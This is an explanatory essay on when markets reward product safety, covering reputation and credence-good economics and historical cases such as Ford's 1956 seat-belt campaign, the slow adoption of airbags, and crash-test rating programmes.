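# Historical cases where safety became a commercial selling point

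## When does a market reward safety?

Making a product safer costs money, and companies in some industries have been much more successful than others at earning it back. Car makers advertise their models' crash-test ratings, but airlines almost never mention accidents, even when their own record is good. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, calls safety arguably the most important quality of commercial aviation, yet finds that airlines rarely compete on it. Economists explain the contrast by what buyers can observe, and by what a seller stands to lose when buyers observe something bad. Whether companies can recover the cost of safety has also been a question for medicines and software, and it is now one for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, and whose makers sell them as reliable.

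### Convergence

Convergence is a period in which a company earns more by making its product safer than the law requires than it would otherwise. The company's accounts show only the profit it made, so any claim of convergence is partly a guess about what it would have earned from a cheaper, less safe product.

Safety measures required by law don't count as a market rewarding safety. If a regulator orders every car maker to fit the same part, people may be much safer, but no maker has chosen safety for the money. Strict rules can also hide what buyers want. A minimum standard may cut off the lower end of the safety range, as Savage points out, and sellers may then look alike whatever their customers would have chosen. Advertising doesn't count either if the product stays the same, because any extra sales come from what buyers believe about safety.

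Up to a point, a company can profit from safety even if buyers don't notice it. In Savage's model, an airline spends e(S) per flight on prevention to reach a safety level S, the probability that the flight does not crash. Each further step of prevention costs more than the one before. A crash costs the airline D, which includes the aircraft, lost staff time, compensation and higher insurance premiums. The expected cost of safety per flight is e(S) + (1 − S)D. It is lowest where e′(S) = D, when one more small step of prevention costs as much as it saves in expected damage. An airline below that level could cut its costs by becoming safer. If that lowest-cost level is above the legal minimum, some safety beyond what the law requires pays for itself. To go higher still, the airline needs passengers who will pay for the extra safety, and they can hardly do that unless they notice it.

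### What buyers can see

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when a buyer learns their quality. A buyer can judge a search good, such as clothing, by inspecting it before purchase, but can judge an experience good, such as wine, only by using it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two ways economists have since used that term. In the first, the seller, such as a mechanic, knows better than the customer what the customer needs. In the second, the good has qualities that are hard to judge even after purchase, such as whether a fishing crew caught the tuna by dolphin-friendly methods.

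Product safety is mostly a credence attribute, a quality that buyers cannot judge even after using the product. An airline's accident risk is one example. Savage cites death risks for 2000 to 2007 of about 1 in 14 million flights for airlines of traditional first-world countries and about 1 in 800,000 for those of the least safe group. Although the second risk is about 17 times higher, passengers on either kind of airline land safely practically every time, so they learn almost nothing about its safety from flying with it.

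Savage classes aviation as a search good because crashes are public knowledge that anyone can look up. That seems generous, since he also argues that crashes are too rare, and their causes often too bizarre, for passengers to rank ordinary airlines by them. The disagreement shows that an attribute's class depends on what someone has published about it. Crashworthiness, or how well a vehicle protects its occupants in a crash, would be a credence attribute for most drivers if nobody crash-tested cars and published the scores.

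*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses an extreme example with used cars to show how trade can collapse when buyers cannot see quality. Suppose that the quality x of the cars varies evenly between 0 and 2, that an owner values a car at x, and that a buyer values it at 1.5x. Both sides could then gain from the sale of every car. But buyers know only the price. At a price p of 2 or less, owners offer only the cars worth p or less to them, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A car of that quality is worth only 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer. Raising the price above 2 brings out no better cars, so no cars are sold at any price.

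If the argument about quality also holds for safety, the market will provide too little of it. Buyers who can't tell which sellers are safer pay a price based on the average. A seller that makes a safer product therefore bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to the industry's reputation, so its best choice is to save the money. In the extreme case, competing airlines would keep cutting safety spending until further cuts would add more to their own crash losses than they saved.

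Savage doubts that airlines have run that race, since aviation is generally extremely safe. One reason he gives is that passengers can recognise a "notorious" airline even if they cannot rank the rest. Another is that passengers dread a crash and so put a large value on avoiding one. When psychologists asked people in 1978 to rate 30 common risks, commercial aviation drew the highest dread score, well above handguns and motorcycles. Akerlof also listed institutions that work against the collapse. Guarantees move the risk to the seller, licences certify a minimum of skill, and brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by avoiding the brand.

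### The reputation condition

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of retaliation by buyers deters a seller from cheating. They assumed that no court enforces the seller's promises and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. In their model, a seller can pass off a poor version as a good one, but all buyers learn of it by the next period and never trust the seller again. The seller stays honest only if the future profits it would lose are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

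A simple condition in the same spirit allows for buyers who may never find out. Let p be the price, c_s the unit cost of the safe version, c_u the unit cost of the unsafe version and r the discount rate per period. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that buyers learn of a cut in safety and hold the seller responsible. A seller that cuts safety for one period saves c_s − c_u on each unit now. A seller that keeps its customers' trust earns p − c_s per unit in every later period. That stream, starting next period and running for ever, is worth (p − c_s)/r today. It is the seller's reputation premium: the extra profit a trusted seller earns on future sales, which it loses if buyers catch it selling an unsafe product. Cutting safety puts the whole premium at risk with probability d, so the seller keeps its product safe if

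c_s − c_u ≤ d(p − c_s)/r

Suppose the price p is 100, a safe unit costs c_s = 90 to make, an unsafe one costs c_u = 85, and the discount rate r is 0.1. Selling safe units earns 10 per unit each period, so the future profits are worth 10/0.1 = 100. Cutting safety saves 5 per unit but carries an expected loss of 100d, where d is the chance of detection, so safety pays only if d is at least 5%. The threshold is the same for a seller that plans to keep cutting until it is caught. At d = 5%, selling safe units forever and selling unsafe units until caught are each worth 110, including the current period's profit.

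The threshold moves a long way when the numbers change.

| Change to the example | Saving per unit | Future profit at stake | Lowest d at which safety pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Price falls to 92 | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| Price falls to 90 | 5 | 0 | No value is enough |
| Discount rate rises to 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| Buyers who learn of the cut take away only a tenth of future profit | 5 | 10 | 50% |
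| Unsafe version brings legal claims of 3 per unit | 2 | 100 | 2% |

Klein and Leffler's main result is that buyers must pay more than the safe version costs to deter a seller from cheating. At a price of 90, which just covers that cost, the seller earns nothing extra from honesty and so has nothing to lose, even if buyers are perfectly informed. Klein and Leffler liken the premium to "protection money". In the example, a price of 90.50 would be enough if detection were certain, but at a detection probability of 5% it takes the full 100. The margin must therefore be larger when dangers are harder to detect, and strong price competition reduces it.

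High margins attract new firms. Klein and Leffler argue that competitors then spend the extra profit on things that would be worthless without the brand, such as a logo, an expensive sign or an advertising campaign. This spending works like collateral because the firm loses it if it cheats customers. Heavy advertising of an empty slogan may therefore show buyers that the seller has a lot to lose, even though it changes nothing in the product.

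The discount rate matters because a company close to failure cares little about profits ten years away. If everyone knows when a firm will make its last sale, no premium can keep it honest in that period, and by Klein and Leffler's reasoning the same problem then spreads back to every earlier period. Evidence from airlines points the same way, but weakly. Savage reports a study of 35 large scheduled US airlines between 1957 and 1986 in which an operating margin one standard deviation below average was associated with a 7.5% higher accident rate. The link held only for the small and middle-sized carriers in the sample, and in a Canadian study higher margins at smaller airlines were associated with more accidents. It is also hard to tell whether poor finances cause crashes or result from them.

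The condition depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is steady sales. A company that expects to grow has more future profit at stake, so a smaller margin will keep it honest, while a shrinking company needs a larger one. The second, that detection destroys all future profit, is much less realistic. Savage cites US evidence from 1960 to 1985 that after a crash, the airline involved lost only about 10 to 15% of one month's demand. If the periods in the example are years, that loss is at most 1.25 per unit, even if every dollar of lost revenue is lost profit, while the cut saves 5. On those figures, customers would not deter the seller even if they were certain to find out.

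Liability can give sellers a reason to supply the safe version even when customers don't. Legal claims over the unsafe version add to c_u and shrink the saving from supplying it. Dulleck and colleagues compared liability and customer pressure in a laboratory market where 936 participants bought and sold a credence good, similar to car repair. The experimenters switched four features on and off in every combination: liability for insufficient quality, the buyer's ability to verify what the seller had supplied, the buyer's ability to recognise a seller from earlier rounds, and competition among sellers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) set out the underlying theory in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*. It implies that either liability or verification should be enough to stop fraud if customers are similar and are in effect committed to a seller once it has made a diagnosis.

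In the laboratory, liability had a large effect, verification had at best a small one, and reputation did little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers still often supplied too little quality. Buyers in these markets knew only how a seller had treated them, so news of cheating could not spread. A real company watched by the press faces a higher d. Even so, reputation may work better when buyers can judge quality after the purchase. It improved markets in earlier experiments on such "experience goods", which Dulleck and colleagues cite.

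### Harm to people outside the sale

The reputation condition leaves out externalities, which are harms to people who neither bought nor sold the product. The unsafe version in the example could do 50 of expected harm per unit to bystanders, and the threshold would stay at 5%, because bystanders have no purchases to withdraw. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1990) gives the case of people who live under flight paths. In principle, they can sue or insure themselves, and the airline then bears the cost through its own insurance premiums. In practice, Moses and Savage note, insurers usually base premiums on the whole industry's record, so a careless airline does not pay the full cost of its carelessness. They see a need for government inspection as well as liability.

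Economists can roughly measure whether markets punish companies for harming outsiders by using an event study, which estimates an event's cost to a company from the abnormal movement of its share price. The researcher estimates how the share normally moves with the market, then subtracts the expected return on the day the news broke from the actual one. Suppose a company worth $10 billion falls by 4% on a day when the market's movement would have predicted a fall of 1%. The abnormal return is −3%, or a loss of $300 million. If fines, damages and clean-up will cost $200 million, the remaining $100 million is an estimate of lost reputation, the business that investors expect customers and partners to take elsewhere. A single case is weak evidence because other news may have broken on the same day or investors may have anticipated the event, so researchers average over many cases.

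Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, applied the method to companies that broke environmental law. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, they collected 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report, and compared them with the fines documented in 148 of the cases. Shareholders lost about as much as the companies paid in legal penalties, so almost none of the loss could be attributed to reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. In newer data, they found smaller share-price losses and, again, no significant reputational penalty on average.

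*Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms* (Jones and Rubin, 2001) proposes the explanation that markets punish companies only for harm to their customers or suppliers. This fits the reputation condition well. A customer who learns that a factory pollutes has learned nothing about its product and has no selfish reason to leave. So when the victims are neither customers nor suppliers, the law has to provide most of the incentive to prevent harm.

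### Four questions

For a market to reward safety, buyers have to be able to tell which sellers are safer before they pay. If they know only that the industry is dangerous, a scare may shrink the whole market. After crashes in Taiwan, according to Savage, demand for the airlines that had not crashed also fell by about 5% for a time.

Buyers can reward safety by paying a higher price for a safer product or by buying more of it at the same price. Praise for a company's safety, or a survey in which people call safety important, is weak evidence of either.

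Whether a market rewards safety depends partly on who bears the harm. A product can protect its buyer while endangering everyone nearby, and the seller may profit from the protection without paying anything for the danger.

A company's incentive to spend on safety can weaken after the crisis that prompted the spending. During a scandal, d is high because reporters, regulators and customers are all watching, but it falls as they watch less. Klein and Leffler note that the gain from cheating grows when buyers forget and new, uninformed ones arrive. Cutting safety spending also saves money immediately, while the resulting accidents may take years to show. Savage judged that an airline that became very careless might go several years without a visibly worse crash rate.

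## Did Ford's 1956 campaign show that safety does not sell?

*Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation, reexamined the figures from Ford's 1956 campaign and concluded that safety had sold well. The campaign became the usual proof that "safety doesn't sell", a saying among American car makers for decades. Ford spent heavily on advertising the crashworthiness of its 1956 models, dropped the subject within months and finished the year behind Chevrolet.

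The belief that safety does not sell is older than Ford's campaign. According to The Henry Ford's *1957 Cornell-Liberty Safety Car* (2016), an article by a curator at the museum, it was conventional wisdom in the first half of the twentieth century. Nash Motors' experience with seat belts then seemed to confirm it. Nash put lap belts into 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only 1,000 had been used. George Romney told Congress in 1957 that customers had wanted the belts taken out.

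But Nash had hardly tried to sell safety. It supplied the belts with its reclining seats. *The Influence of Ralph Nader's Book, Unsafe at Any Speed, on Automobile Print Advertising* (Gringhuis, 1969) describes a billboard that showed a grandmotherly woman asleep in a reclining seat, held in place by a belt. Nash said some owners didn't know they had belts and others couldn't find them under the seat. The fact that people ignored belts they never asked for is poor evidence of what other people would pay for one.

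### The Lifeguard package

By the early 1950s researchers knew much more about how crashes injure people. A Cornell University project collected reports from police and doctors, and found that being thrown out of the car more than doubled the risk of significant injury, though many drivers believed it was safer. In 1955 Ford compared 81 cars that had belts with 81 that did not, matched by make, weight, speed and type of accident, and found that belts reduced injuries by about 60%.

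Ford sold the results of its safety research under the name "Lifeguard Design". All its 1956 cars had door latches that resisted bursting open, a mirror with a plastic backing to hold broken glass, and a steering wheel whose hub sat well below the rim, so the wheel collapsed slowly under the driver's chest. Padding for the instrument panel and sun visors was a $16 option, or $25 with seat belts. Ronan reports that Ford supplied the padding and belts at cost. Fitting a pair of belts could add another $12.

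Ford had a financial reason to leave belts optional. Each belt cost a manufacturer about $5, so putting five in each of the 1.5 million cars Ford expected to sell would have cost $37.5 million, for a device few customers knew much about.

Robert McNamara, the vice-president in charge of the Ford Division, which made Ford-brand cars, championed the campaign. To pay for it, Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, or about $5 million, to about $21.8 million, and set aside a third of the total, about $7.3 million, for safety. The advertisements started in September 1955. Ford sent its dealers brochures that compared photographs of crashed Fords and crashed Chevrolets, and in live television tests a crane lifted a whole car by a seat belt.

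In late January 1956, Ford's top management ordered the public relations department to play down safety and promote styling and performance. The new advertisements appeared in March, and by late summer Ford's advertising no longer mentioned safety. The safety equipment stayed on sale through at least the 1959 models, according to *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, a motoring-history article from Mac's Motor City Garage.

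### What buyers did

Orders for the optional parts are the most direct evidence of demand, because customers paid extra for them. Ford said in a November 1956 press release that 45% of buyers had ordered padding and one in seven had ordered belts. Ronan also gives a lower figure for belts, 11.2%. Across the Ford Division's roughly 1.47 million customers, that is a difference of about 45,000 cars. Later accounts differ again, with University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022) giving 14% for the whole package and Curbside Classic's *1956 Ford Customline a New Flavor in an Old Wrapper* giving 20% for belts.

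Some customers who wanted seat belts may not have been able to get them. McNamara told a House subcommittee in 1956 that Ford had suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making 50 a month, and that it could not keep its dealers stocked.

Ford claimed that no option in its history had caught on so fast. In their first years, 6% of customers had bought tinted glass, 4% power steering and 25% an automatic transmission. Padding had an advantage in this comparison because Ford sold it at cost for $16, while an automatic transmission was a major purchase. A comparison with other makes is more useful. Ronan estimates that at most 5 to 7% of all buyers of 1956 cars bought belts. Excluding Ford's customers, using the lower count for Ford, leaves roughly 3 to 6% among other buyers. Ford's customers thus bought belts two to four times as often, even though its main rivals also offered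 them that year. Advertising probably explains much of the difference, although Ford may also have attracted more cautious drivers. Still, about six in seven of Ford's customers did not buy belts.

People's stated motives are weaker evidence. McNamara released questionnaire data in 1957 in which 14% of Ford buyers named safety as their most important reason for choosing the car. At the Chicago automobile show, 31% of those who wanted a Ford had given safety as their main reason. Gringhuis heard a different account from John Crawford, whom an advertising agency had sent to an automobile show in 1956 to see what interested people. Crawford watched visitors kick tyres and admire the styling, and heard almost nothing about safety until he reached the lobby. There, researchers in white coats were asking people what was most important about the new cars, and visitors would think for a moment, then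 mention the safety features. Crawford suspected they were giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

Ford supplied most of the favourable numbers (the 45%, the one in seven and the 14%), and McNamara had his own judgement to defend by the time the company published them. Some Ford Division officials said the campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than expected, which is very close to 14% of the division's customers (about 206,000). If they based their figure on that 14%, they assumed every buyer who put safety first would otherwise have bought another make.

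The market shares are more independent, since Ronan took them from registrations in a trade yearbook. Ford Motor Company's share rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while General Motors (GM) stayed at 50.8% and Chrysler fell from 16.8% to 15.5%. Ronan reports that the industry's factory sales fell 26.6%, although the production totals in the same study imply a fall of about 15%. Either way, Ford kept its share of a shrinking market, which would have been very unlikely if talk of safety had been driving its customers to other makes.

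These company totals include Mercury and Lincoln. The sources disagree about whether the Ford car or Chevrolet did better, the contest that mattered most to Ford. The blog post *Sales Ad Saturday* prefers production figures, because each company accused the other of registering unsold cars to inflate its sales. Gringhuis reports that Ford's own market researchers reviewed the campaign in 1966 and called it a success by every measure.

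| Measure, 1955 to 1956 | Ford car | Chevrolet | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | 21.9% to 23.1% | 22.8% to 26.3% | Ronan |
| Change in share, by model year | Down 0.02 points | Up 2.8 points | Ford's researchers, in Gringhuis |
| Production, by model year | Down 3% | Down 8% | *Sales Ad Saturday* |

Even better records would not show how the campaign affected sales, because too much else changed in the same year. Chevrolet had restyled its cars, while Ford had hardly altered its own. Chevrolet's V8 engine, new in 1955, was attracting buyers, and its cars were winning stock-car races. Ford ran a price promotion late in the season. Its safety advertising lasted only about half the model year, but the annual market share covers the whole year. To isolate the campaign's effect, Ford would have had to run it in some cities and not in others.

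Market share also doesn't measure profit, which is the test of convergence. Since Ford sold the options at cost, any return had to come from selling more cars. Nobody knows how many extra cars the campaign sold. The additional advertising cost Ford about $25 per extra car if the number was 200,000, and about $500 if it was 10,000.

### Why Ford retreated

Ford's executives blamed falling sales for the end of the campaign. The company had competed well until late December 1955, when GM began to pull ahead. Henry Ford II supposedly remarked that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars", a line that Curbside Classic repeats without a source. But a common explanation is that McNamara turned to safety because he expected a bad year with a car that looked much like the previous year's. If so, weak sales were the reason for starting the campaign as well as ending it.

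McNamara also seems to have believed in the cause. Many older executives at Ford, and others who had come from GM, thought any mention of accidents would put customers off. McNamara showed them Cornell's findings and warned that if the industry did not act on safety, the government soon would. He won their approval, but those who had doubted the campaign were unlikely to defend it once Chevrolet took the lead.

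GM had opposed belts from the start. It refused to help fund the Cornell research, to which Ford and Chrysler gave $600,000 between 1955 and 1957. GM's safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, chaired an industry committee whose 1955 report held that belts were not essential for safe driving and that carmakers should not offer them even as an option. The report cited an experiment in which researchers belted drugged dogs into a cage and dropped it. The dogs suffered internal injuries, but one engineer pointed out that the restraints were window-washers' belts strapped across their stomachs. Ford and Chrysler refused to accept the report, and the committee never published it. But GM began offering belts in late 1955, after Ford's campaign had started.

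Ralph Nader, the safety campaigner who wrote *Unsafe at Any Speed*, alleged that GM then got the campaign stopped. By Nader's account, a GM executive, with the approval of GM's president, telephoned Ford's head of sales in December 1955 to object. Others at GM appealed to former colleagues in senior posts at Ford, including its chairman, Ernest Breech. They argued that talk of crashes spoiled the public's pleasure in driving and so hurt sales of every make.

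That argument was at least in GM's interest. With half the market, GM would have borne about half of any general fall in demand, and Ford little more than a quarter. We can't tell from Ford's market share whether GM was right, because a loss spread evenly over all makers leaves their shares unchanged. The industry did sell fewer cars in 1956, but Ronan offers no evidence that Ford's advertisements caused the drop.

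Ronan's only source for the telephone call and the appeals is Nader. The dates don't show which explanation is right, since the alleged call and Chevrolet's surge both came in December and the order to change course followed in January. The two explanations could also both be true, because executives who already disliked the campaign would have listened more readily to GM when sales were slipping. The University of Illinois Archives describes the reasons for the change as still debated.

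### Demand or indifference?

Ronan concludes that seat belts were "very salable" and that Ford gave up too soon, setting back car safety by almost a decade. The equipment seems to have worked. When Cornell researchers studied accidents involving 1956 Fords, they found up to 60% fewer door openings and half as many chest injuries. Ronan also attributes 200,000 unnecessary deaths to a ten-year delay in adopting belts. That number is ten times Ford's estimate of 20,000 lives saved a year, which assumes that every vehicle had belts. A longer campaign would have had to persuade the large majority of customers who declined belts in 1956.

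Later writers are generally less positive about the campaign. Mac's Motor City Garage finds little evidence that it cost Ford sales, but thinks most buyers "mainly just tuned out". The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* notes that selling safety did not increase car sales. By contrast, Curbside Classic's *Vintage Brochure 1956 Ford Seat Belts Selling Safety Ahead of Its Time* considers the orders for belts and padding far from a failure, given how unfamiliar these products were.

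Much of this disagreement is about what counts as selling. Ronan counts the people who bought safety options, and many did for a first year. The sceptics ask whether safety decided which car people bought, and for most buyers it apparently did not. Gringhuis agrees with the sceptics and blames Ford's emphasis on safety. Rival makers mentioned safety briefly and then went back to styling and horsepower, so their customers could feel they were getting everything. Chevrolet advertised its 225 horsepower as a way to gain "extra seconds of safety".

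Rivals could do this because buyers had no way to check. The industry had no agreed standard for belts until late 1955, and customers could not judge a belt by looking at it. When Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, tested 39 brands early in 1956, 26 failed, including belts that Chevrolet offered as an option. Ford had the research to support its claims, but customers in a showroom saw two companies both saying their cars were safe.

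The industry remembered the episode as a plain rejection by the public. *Autos*, a 1963 report in Time, repeated that Ford had given up on belts when buyers did not respond. It also said that belt sales had tripled since 1960, to $63 million a year, helped by laws in six states requiring belts. Congress passed a federal car-safety law in 1966, ten years after McNamara's warning, and Ronan thinks Ford's retreat may have helped bring it about.

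## How did crash protection become something car makers compete on?

Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965. The next year Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, under which the Secretary of Transportation sets safety standards for new cars. Standard 208, issued in 1967, required seat belts in every car. After that, car makers could no longer compete by offering belts or save money by leaving them out.

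Few people wore the belts, so regulators turned to "passive restraints", which work without any action by the occupant. One kind was an automatic belt, which was fixed to the door and wrapped round the occupant as it closed. The other was the airbag, a nylon bag folded into the steering wheel or dashboard. When sensors detect a severe frontal crash, they ignite a propellant whose gas fills the driver's bag in about 30 milliseconds, because occupants start to leave their seats within 40 milliseconds of the first contact. Nader had called for passive protection in general and mentioned airbags only in passing, according to Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags*.

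American car makers resisted airbags for most of the next twenty years and then began to advertise them.

### GM's first airbags

Ford planned to offer airbags on its large 1971 models, but in late 1969 its chief body engineer reported serious defects. In tests, child-sized dummies sitting too near the bag had suffered the equivalent of fatal injuries. GM went ahead, repeating much of Ford's research because antitrust law kept the two companies from working together. It put airbags in 1,000 Chevrolets for a trial in 1973, then sold them as an option on full-size Oldsmobiles, Buicks and Cadillacs in the 1974 to 1976 model years. The option cost from $181 on a 1974 Buick to $300 on a 1976 Cadillac, or about $800 to $1,150 in 2010 dollars.

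GM had installed tooling for 100,000 airbag cars a year. In three years it made 10,321, about 3% of what it could have built.

The Wall Street Journal accused GM and its dealers of discouraging airbag sales. Invention & Technology calls the accusation bizarre because GM had spent so much on engineering, but a company can invest heavily in a product and still sell it badly. *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System*, a study done to support the government's later airbag effort, drew on GM's documents and interviews with dealers and consumers. It concluded that sellers would first have to calm the fears and doubts that let people dismiss airbags as poor value.

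GM had little data to show that its airbags worked. *Air Bag Update* (Smith, 1977) reported that about 11,000 GM airbag cars had covered more than 400 million miles, which was too little to support statistical conclusions. At the death rates of the time, roughly a dozen deaths would be expected over that distance, so even a large improvement would have been hard to distinguish from luck. Like its customers, GM could not tell from experience how much the airbags helped. GM's own accident investigators later estimated that the bags cut serious injuries to drivers in frontal crashes by 8 to 21%. For passengers, they found fewer severe injuries but about a third more minor ones.

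Eaton, the supplier that had developed airbags with Ford, also gave up on them in 1978, citing a limited market and the threat of product-liability suits. Liability can push sellers towards safety, but in this case it also made selling a new safety device riskier than selling none.

### Fifteen years of rule-making

Meanwhile, regulators kept changing their minds about whether to require passive restraints. They issued about 60 notices on the subject, as Justice Byron White wrote for the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983).

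| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1969 | The Department of Transportation proposes a passive-restraint rule |
| 1972 | The department requires passive protection in the front seats of cars built after August 1975 |
| 1974 | Congress bans the ignition interlock, which many makers had chosen as an interim measure |
| 1976 | Secretary William Coleman suspends the rule |
| 1977 | Secretary Brock Adams brings it back, for large cars from the 1982 model year and all cars by 1984 |
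| 1981 | The Reagan administration withdraws it |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court rules that the withdrawal was unlawful |
| 1984 | The department issues a new rule, with a phase-in from September 1986 |

The interlock stopped a car from starting until the front-seat occupants had fastened their belts, and drivers hated it. In 1976, Coleman thought passive restraints were practical and affordable, but with that kind of reaction in mind, he expected widespread public resistance. He proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars to win people over, which Adams cancelled as unnecessary.

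The 1977 rule let car makers choose between airbags and automatic belts. Regulators assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags. By 1981, car makers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, mostly a type that owners could detach and leave off for good. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the standards, then argued that the rule might therefore save very few lives, at a cost of about $1 billion.

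The insurer State Farm and a trade association of insurers challenged the withdrawal in court. Insurers had a financial interest in the outcome because they pay for the injuries. In June 1983, all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that NHTSA had acted unlawfully, because it had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. Five of them also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. Justice White wrote, in a passage Nader later quoted, that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag".

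The Court sent the question back to the agency without requiring airbags. The rule that followed in 1984 again let car makers choose which type of passive restraint to fit. A Justice Department brief describes a four-year phase-in, after which every new car needed some kind of passive restraint. By the end of the phase-in, makers were choosing airbags in large numbers.

### Iacocca changes sides

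Lee Iacocca, the chairman of Chrysler, had been one of the airbag's best-known opponents. In the early 1970s, when he was still at Ford, he and Henry Ford II went to Washington to ask President Nixon for relief from the passive-restraint rules. In his 1984 autobiography, which Nader quotes, Iacocca wrote that he had been speaking out against airbags since their invention.

In 1988 Chrysler made driver airbags standard on six car lines: the Dodge Daytona and Diplomat, the Plymouth Gran Fury, the Chrysler Fifth Avenue, and the LeBaron coupe and convertible (Automotive Fleet, *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags*, 1988). For 1990 it put them in every car it built in the United States. Iacocca promoted the airbags in television commercials and full-page newspaper advertisements. Nader recalls in *Airbags and Nixon* that Iacocca also accepted a safety award for the decision.

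Unlike Ford and GM, Chrysler fitted airbags to every car, so buyers didn't have to ask for one. Mercedes-Benz and Ford had brought airbags back earlier. Mercedes-Benz offered them in the 1984 model year, and Ford made a driver's airbag an $815 option on two of its 1986 models. For the 1990 model year, Ford planned to install airbags in a million cars, Chrysler in 700,000 to 900,000 and GM in 500,000, according to a letter NHTSA wrote to a consumer.

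*New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life* (Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner, 2012) reports that Chrysler said at the time that regulation was its main reason for fitting airbags. This makes sense even though the rule did not require airbags. In 1974 a Buick customer could pay $181 for an airbag or go without. By 1990 a maker had to fit either an airbag or an automatic belt, and customers disliked automatic belts. Some got in the way when people climbed in. Others ran along a motorised track and left the occupant to fasten a separate lap belt, which many forgot to do. Because makers could no longer take the cheaper option of fitting neither, the airbag only had to be worth more to customers than an automatic belt.

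Airbags added less protection for drivers who wore a belt than the advertising might suggest. A GM study in 1989 estimated that belts alone cut a driver's risk of death by about 42%, and belts with an airbag by 47%. So for drivers who wore a belt, the airbag removed about 9% of the remaining risk. For those who wore no belt, it cut the risk by 18%.

### What buyers would pay for an airbag

In *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, Mannering and Winston (1995) found that car makers offered airbags because buyers were willing to pay for them, and that buyers grew more willing as they heard about real crashes from the media and friends. They conclude that the market worked efficiently and that the case for safety regulation is doubtful.

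Buyers clearly wanted airbags by the early 1990s, but the law had already ruled out the cheapest cars. The Mannering and Winston result therefore does not show how many people would have paid for an airbag if they could still have bought a car with only ordinary belts.

Rohlfs and colleagues estimated how much buyers would pay for airbags. Makers usually added airbags to a model in a particular year, so the researchers compared the used-car prices of model years just before and after the change. In 1991 a driver's airbag added an estimated $2,000 to $8,000 to a car's price, in 2010 dollars. The premium then fell by $300 to $1,100 a year and was negative by the early 2000s.

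The premium for airbags could fall without people losing interest in them. When few cars had airbags, the people who wanted them most competed for those cars and set the price. As supply grew, makers had to sell to people who wanted them less. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996 and found that safety-conscious drivers were the most likely to buy cars with airbags. The 1991 price is therefore a poor guide to what a typical driver would have paid.

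Rohlfs and colleagues estimate that a driver's airbag prevented about 20 deaths per million vehicles a year, or one death for every 5,000 cars over ten years. Someone who paid a $2,000 premium for the airbag was acting as if their life were worth $10 million, which is within the usual range of such estimates. At $8,000, the implied value of a life is $40 million, which is hard to believe even of very cautious people. The researchers call their estimates imprecise, and the lower end seems more likely to be right.

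The number from surveys of ordinary buyers is lower. The share of consumers who said they would pay $500 for an airbag (about $800 in 2010 dollars) rose from 29% in 1990 to 44% in 1992, still a minority. Adjusted for inflation, $500 was close to the price at which GM had failed to sell airbags in 1974.

### Law, information or taste?

Opinion polls suggest that a change in public taste was not the main cause. In 1978, 58% of Americans supported efforts to make automatic belts or airbags mandatory. The share in favour of requiring airbags was 60% in 1984 and 66% in 1997. Most people thought airbags were a good idea long before they could easily buy one. Willingness to pay for them rose much faster between 1990 and 1992, as Chrysler was advertising airbags and the first drivers were walking away from crashes in cars that had them. That rise looks like the result of people learning that airbags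 worked.

The law probably mattered most for the timing. Mercedes sold airbags before the 1984 rule took effect, so luxury makers would have offered them anyway. In ordinary cars, airbags were rare until the phase-in was under way, and by 1992 more than half of all new cars had at least one. Information from cars on the road explains why makers chose airbags when the law also allowed automatic belts. Without the rule, that information would have taken years longer to build up, because hardly anyone would have been driving cars with airbags.

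Chrysler's advantage did not last. In 1991 Congress ordered makers to put airbags in all new passenger vehicles by the late 1990s. Invention & Technology describes this as ratifying what the market was already doing. But the order also ended the period when airbags were a selling point, less than ten years after it began.

### From barrier to grade

Buyers could see whether a car had an airbag, but not how its frame would crumple or whether the steering column would be driven into the driver's chest. NHTSA began publishing that kind of information in 1979 through its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), which crashes cars into a rigid wall at 35 mph. The legal standard used 30 mph, and the extra 5 mph raises the energy of the crash by 36%, enough to show differences between cars that had all passed. At first the agency released the raw dummy readings, which meant little to most people. Starting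 with the 1994 models, it converted them into ratings of one to five stars.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit that insurers' associations set up in 1959, added its own frontal test in 1995. Euro NCAP followed in 1997 with the backing of seven European governments, the European Commission, and motoring and consumer groups. These programmes can only embarrass a car maker with poor results, not keep its cars off the market.

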